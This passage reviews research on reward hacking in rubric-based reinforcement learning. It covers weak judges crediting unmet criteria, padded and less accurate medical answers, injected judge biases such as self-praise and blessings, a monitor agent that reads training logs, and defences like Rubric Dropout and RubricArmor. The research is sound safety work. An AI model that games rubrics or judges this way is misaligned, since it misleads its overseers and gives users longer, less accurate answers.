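| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Training with this judge improved the model at first. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 350, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. The panel gave higher scores to policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

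The share of new credits that are wrong could rise simply because the policy runs out of real improvements. If the policy first gains 61 correct credits and 39 wrong ones, and later gains 14 correct and 26 wrong, the share rises from 39% to 65% even though the number of wrong credits falls. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of wrong credits actually increased during training, but the panel's score levelled off, which is more direct evidence that the policy had stopped improving.

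They call their rates lower bounds because a criterion counts as wrongly credited only if all three panel models reject it. This assumes that the panel is right when it is unanimous. On about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each subject, the panel models had macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so some of the exploitation recorded under the strong judge may be mistakes by the panel. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5.

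The team also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. A different model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. The original model scored 0.214. When trained with the weak judge, the model's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the weak-judge model lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is 19%.

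The team had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judges wrongly gave credit in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples below pair invented answers with criteria paraphrased from a RubricHub rubric on nursemaid's elbow, which is reprinted in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

| Kind of error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
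|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Less common after age 5 and very rare after 7 | "It is less common after 5." |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Rare in older children because bone and ligament have developed | "Older children rarely get it." |
| Accepting the right topic without the precise claim | 29.4% | Most common between 2 and 3 years | "It mostly affects small children." |

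The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both judges made all three kinds, in nearly the same proportions.

### Stopping without a panel

Three frontier models are expensive to consult throughout training, so the team looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They placed the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers to each question, and measured how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is

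average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, the gap is log 0.25 − log 0.5, or about −0.69. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write as if it could see the rubric, even when it can't.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no sign that training should stop. Stopping at the right time made only a small difference, however. In medicine with the weak judge, the checkpoint with the highest training reward scored 0.45% to 1.81% below the best checkpoint on the panel, depending on the size of the policy, while the checkpoint chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13% below it.

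In the same experiment, the panel gave the original model 0.75 on medical questions when the model's prompt included the rubric, but only 0.25 when it didn't. The model could already meet most of the criteria when given them. The policy is never given the rubric during training, so an obvious strategy is to mention everything a rubric might cover.

### A higher rubric score and a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether the strong judge was enough to prevent reward hacking. The panel compared answers from the medical model trained with that judge to the original model's answers on 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

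The paper's table of counts, which leaves out questions where either comparison ended in a tie, works out to slightly different figures of 86.3% and 82.2%. On 304 of the remaining 432 questions, the panel preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric and the original model when judging without it.

In the comparison without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

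| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three panel models rated the trained model lower overall, by 0.74 to 1.39 points. Elsewhere the paper reports an overall decline of 0.95 for this run, probably because that comparison used only GPT-5.4. In the three-model comparison, GPT-5.4's ratings fell by 0.94.

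The overall decline was smaller with the strong judge than with the weak one, at 0.95 points versus 2.26 in medicine and 0.31 versus 1.65 in science. Each configuration had only one training run, so chance differences between runs may account for part of these gaps.

In the second comparison, the panel's models did not use the question's rubric, but they were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions favoured the original model, because the trained model's answers had nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. No human readers compared the two sets of answers, and some patients might prefer the fuller ones. But the trained model's answers were also rated lower for factual accuracy, which few patients would want.

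The conflict was milder on HealthBench, where the answers became only about two thirds longer. The panel preferred the trained model on 68% of questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 57% when it didn't. The overall rating fell by 0.24.

### Including things and avoiding things

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics rewarded the model for including many things and for avoiding very few. They had an LLM classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward including something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward avoiding something, such as a false statement, accounted for 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

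The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. The nursemaid's elbow rubric is an extreme case. An age range alone would answer the question, and the rubric calls for a brief answer. Yet one criterion requires two names for the condition to appear at least twice each, another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and a third requires a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors.

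Suppose a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, of which 27 require the answer to include something and three require it to avoid something. A policy adds a page of loosely related facts to its answer. The page meets three more of the 27 criteria but includes a false claim, which fails one of the other three. The reward still rises by 2/30, or about 0.07. If the answer had a false claim before this, it had already failed the criterion "contains no medically incorrect statements", and further errors don't lower the reward. This may have happened often, because the original model earned only 36.2% of the available credit on criteria about correctness.

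Training changed the answers as this explanation predicts. The share of credit earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on criteria for including something and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on criteria for avoiding something. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

The team also followed each question through training. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were incorrect was not correlated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). Longer answers therefore seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

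These are correlations, and length, errors and rubric score could all have risen during training for some other reason. Mahmoud and colleagues propose changing the rubric's weights or adding penalties for specific faults, which would test the explanation directly. If the imbalance is the cause, a model trained on a more balanced rubric should write shorter answers with fewer errors.

### Adding a known bias to the judge

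In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases or when the policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by adding a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

biased score = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The clean score comes from an ordinary LLM judge with a rubric. On a scale from 0 to 1, an answer with a clean score of 0.6 and the chosen feature would get 1.1, more than a perfect answer without it. Most real biases are probably smaller, but the team also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 in some settings and found similar patterns.

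The policy was Qwen3-4B, and the features were specific words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The team tested each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. They marked the start of hacking as the step where the biased score had diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Feature | Dataset | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio early in training |
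|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Specific words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Specific words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Blessings | VerInstruct | No hacking | – |
| Format | HealthBench | No hacking | – |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 20 of 100 successful answers contained a blessing and 10 of 100 unsuccessful ones did, the odds would be 20/80 and 10/90, and the ratio would be 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

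Hacking generally began earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that if a feature often occurs in good answers, training reinforces it along with whatever made those answers good. Mentions of goblins could be reinforced in a similar way, by appearing in jokes that annotators liked. But there were only six cases, and the two slowest both involved self-praise, which may be slow for other reasons. A feature's initial frequency probably matters too. Wang and colleagues think hacking may not have occurred in the other two settings because blessings are rare in instruction-following answers and the chosen format is rare in medical ones.

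Once hacking began, the feature usually spread quickly. The exception was on VerInstruct, where the format's share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. The format may have been hard for the model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other features in 95% to 100%.

The hacked models were worse at the task than models trained on the clean score. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8 and the cleanly trained one 47.4. The model trained with a bonus for specific words scored 44.4, the one with a bonus for blessings 43.2, and the one with a bonus for self-praise 36.1. The first two biases removed most of the gain from training, and self-praise left the model worse than it was before training. Arena-Hard scores did not always show the damage. The self-praising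 model from VerInstruct scored 10.5 on that benchmark, and the cleanly trained one scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shared some of the preferences the model had learned to satisfy.

They also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began, without access to the clean score. Its best version's estimates differed from the reference steps by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. Two simpler monitors, which examined the logs one step at a time, each missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

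### Evidence that rubric rewards help

Training on a rubric often improves a model. Both the clean CHERRL run and the strong-judge medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues raised the HealthBench score. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench for Rubrics as Rewards, a 2025 method, compared with training on a judge's overall rating.

HealthBench also uses rubrics, so a model could gain on it by learning to satisfy rubrics in general. But the same 2025 method also gained up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that needs no judge. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates corrected for answer length. Training with rubrics from a single LLM prompt raised the rate from 15.6% to 18.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 28.9% to 30.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one. An LLM still judged those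 comparisons, but the gains can't come from length alone.

### Leaving out criteria at random

Many rubrics contain generic criteria such as "well-organized". If the same criterion counts at every training step, a policy can learn one template that satisfies it on every question. Yang, Guo and colleagues propose Rubric Dropout, which removes a random 30% to 50% of each question's criteria from the reward at each step. All 16 answers to a question are scored against the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable.

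Randomly removing criteria leaves the ranking of answers unchanged on average, but it adds more noise to an advantage that depends on one criterion than to one spread over several. Suppose two answers are each 4 points ahead of the average, the first through one criterion worth 4 points and the second through four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of removal, the variance of the lead is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4² = 4 for the first answer and 4 × (0.5 × 0.5 × 1²) = 1 for the second. A policy should therefore learn broad improvements more reliably than tricks that satisfy a single criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

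They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and measured quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on questions from other datasets. These are the results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters:

| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, 50% dropout | Science, full rubric | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score during training | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Average score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
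| Criteria that only the training judge accepted | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |
| Training reward, full rubric | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge and hardly affected the training reward, but it mainly slowed the decline after the peak. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have produced a better model than training with dropout to step 600. Finding that point requires regular checks with a better judge, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Dropout seems most useful when a developer can't afford those checks.

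The gains in medicine are also uncertain. The largest was 3 points, for a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 23.2 without dropout and 26.2 with it, but a second dropout run with the same settings averaged 23.1. Removing too much of the rubric can also lower scores, as it did for the largest medical model, which averaged 28.2 with the full rubric and 27.7 with 60% dropout.

Random removal also works poorly when several criteria repeat one requirement. With three near-copies and 50% dropout, the chance of removing all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. A variant called Block Dropout raises this to 50% by grouping criteria with similar wording and removing them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the two subjects and three model sizes. However, the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of two medical runs with ordinary dropout. Block Dropout scored 25.9, slightly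 below the stronger run's 26.2.

### Changing the rubric

Dropout can't penalise a fault the rubric doesn't cover. One solution is to update the rubric during training. In 2025, MohammadHossein Rezaei and colleagues proposed adding criteria based on comparing the policy's answers with reference answers. EvoRubrics, a 2026 method, trains the policy and the model that writes the rubric together.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues object that such methods respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown, and that they tie rubric writing to the training run. Mahmoud and colleagues list updated rubrics as one of the remedies still to be tested on the problem they found.

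The alternative that Yang, Zhang and colleagues propose, RubricArmor, repairs the rubric before training begins. It repeats these steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task, and describes the defect.
2. A separate judge, which does not see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
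4. The method keeps the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other criteria intact.

In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris. An answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the repair added a criterion for the city's location.

Across nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics from a single prompt scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for RubricArmor and 74.0% for the best competing method. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark, so the gain came mainly from better criteria. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing actual bad answers.

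Models trained on the repaired rubrics also improved more. On the hardest HealthBench questions, the model with 7 billion parameters scored 28.9 before training, 29.6 after training with single-prompt rubrics and 32.2 with RubricArmor. The main drawback is that every question needs several rounds of LLM calls, although more than half of the questions stopped early after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision. Mistakes by the judge that confirms defects can also enter the rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not measure the exploitation rate, and they describe their evidence that the method reduces reward hacking as indirect.

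### Testing rubrics with questions that have no answer

*ImpossibleRubrics* stress-tests models that write rubrics, using 169 questions that call for a firm conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. A model writes a rubric from the question and evidence, and an attacker then tries to score well with a dishonest answer. The rubric fails if that answer scores at least as high as a prepared honest one and a checking model confirms that the dishonest answer makes unsupported claims.

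One question was about the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence includes no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric with one criterion that gave full marks for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials proved that the drug has no effect. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the evidence gave no such probability, scored 36.

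Attackers beat 8% to 26% of the rubrics on 150 questions, depending on which of 11 models wrote the rubrics. On 45 questions chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. On those same 45, attackers never beat rubrics written from a prepared statement of what the evidence did and did not support. The hard part was therefore recognising that the question had no answer, not writing criteria for it.

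Qin and colleagues also told three models to make sure their rubrics rewarded faithful use of the evidence. On the 45 hard questions, the failure rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was larger than chance would easily explain, and that result is uncorrected for the three comparisons. Qin and colleagues did not test whether the new rubrics also rewarded refusing to answer questions that have answers, which would be a serious problem in training.

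These rates depend heavily on the model that checks the attacks. In one test, Qin and colleagues changed only the checking model and kept the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. Developers comparing two rubric writers therefore need to use the same checking model for both.
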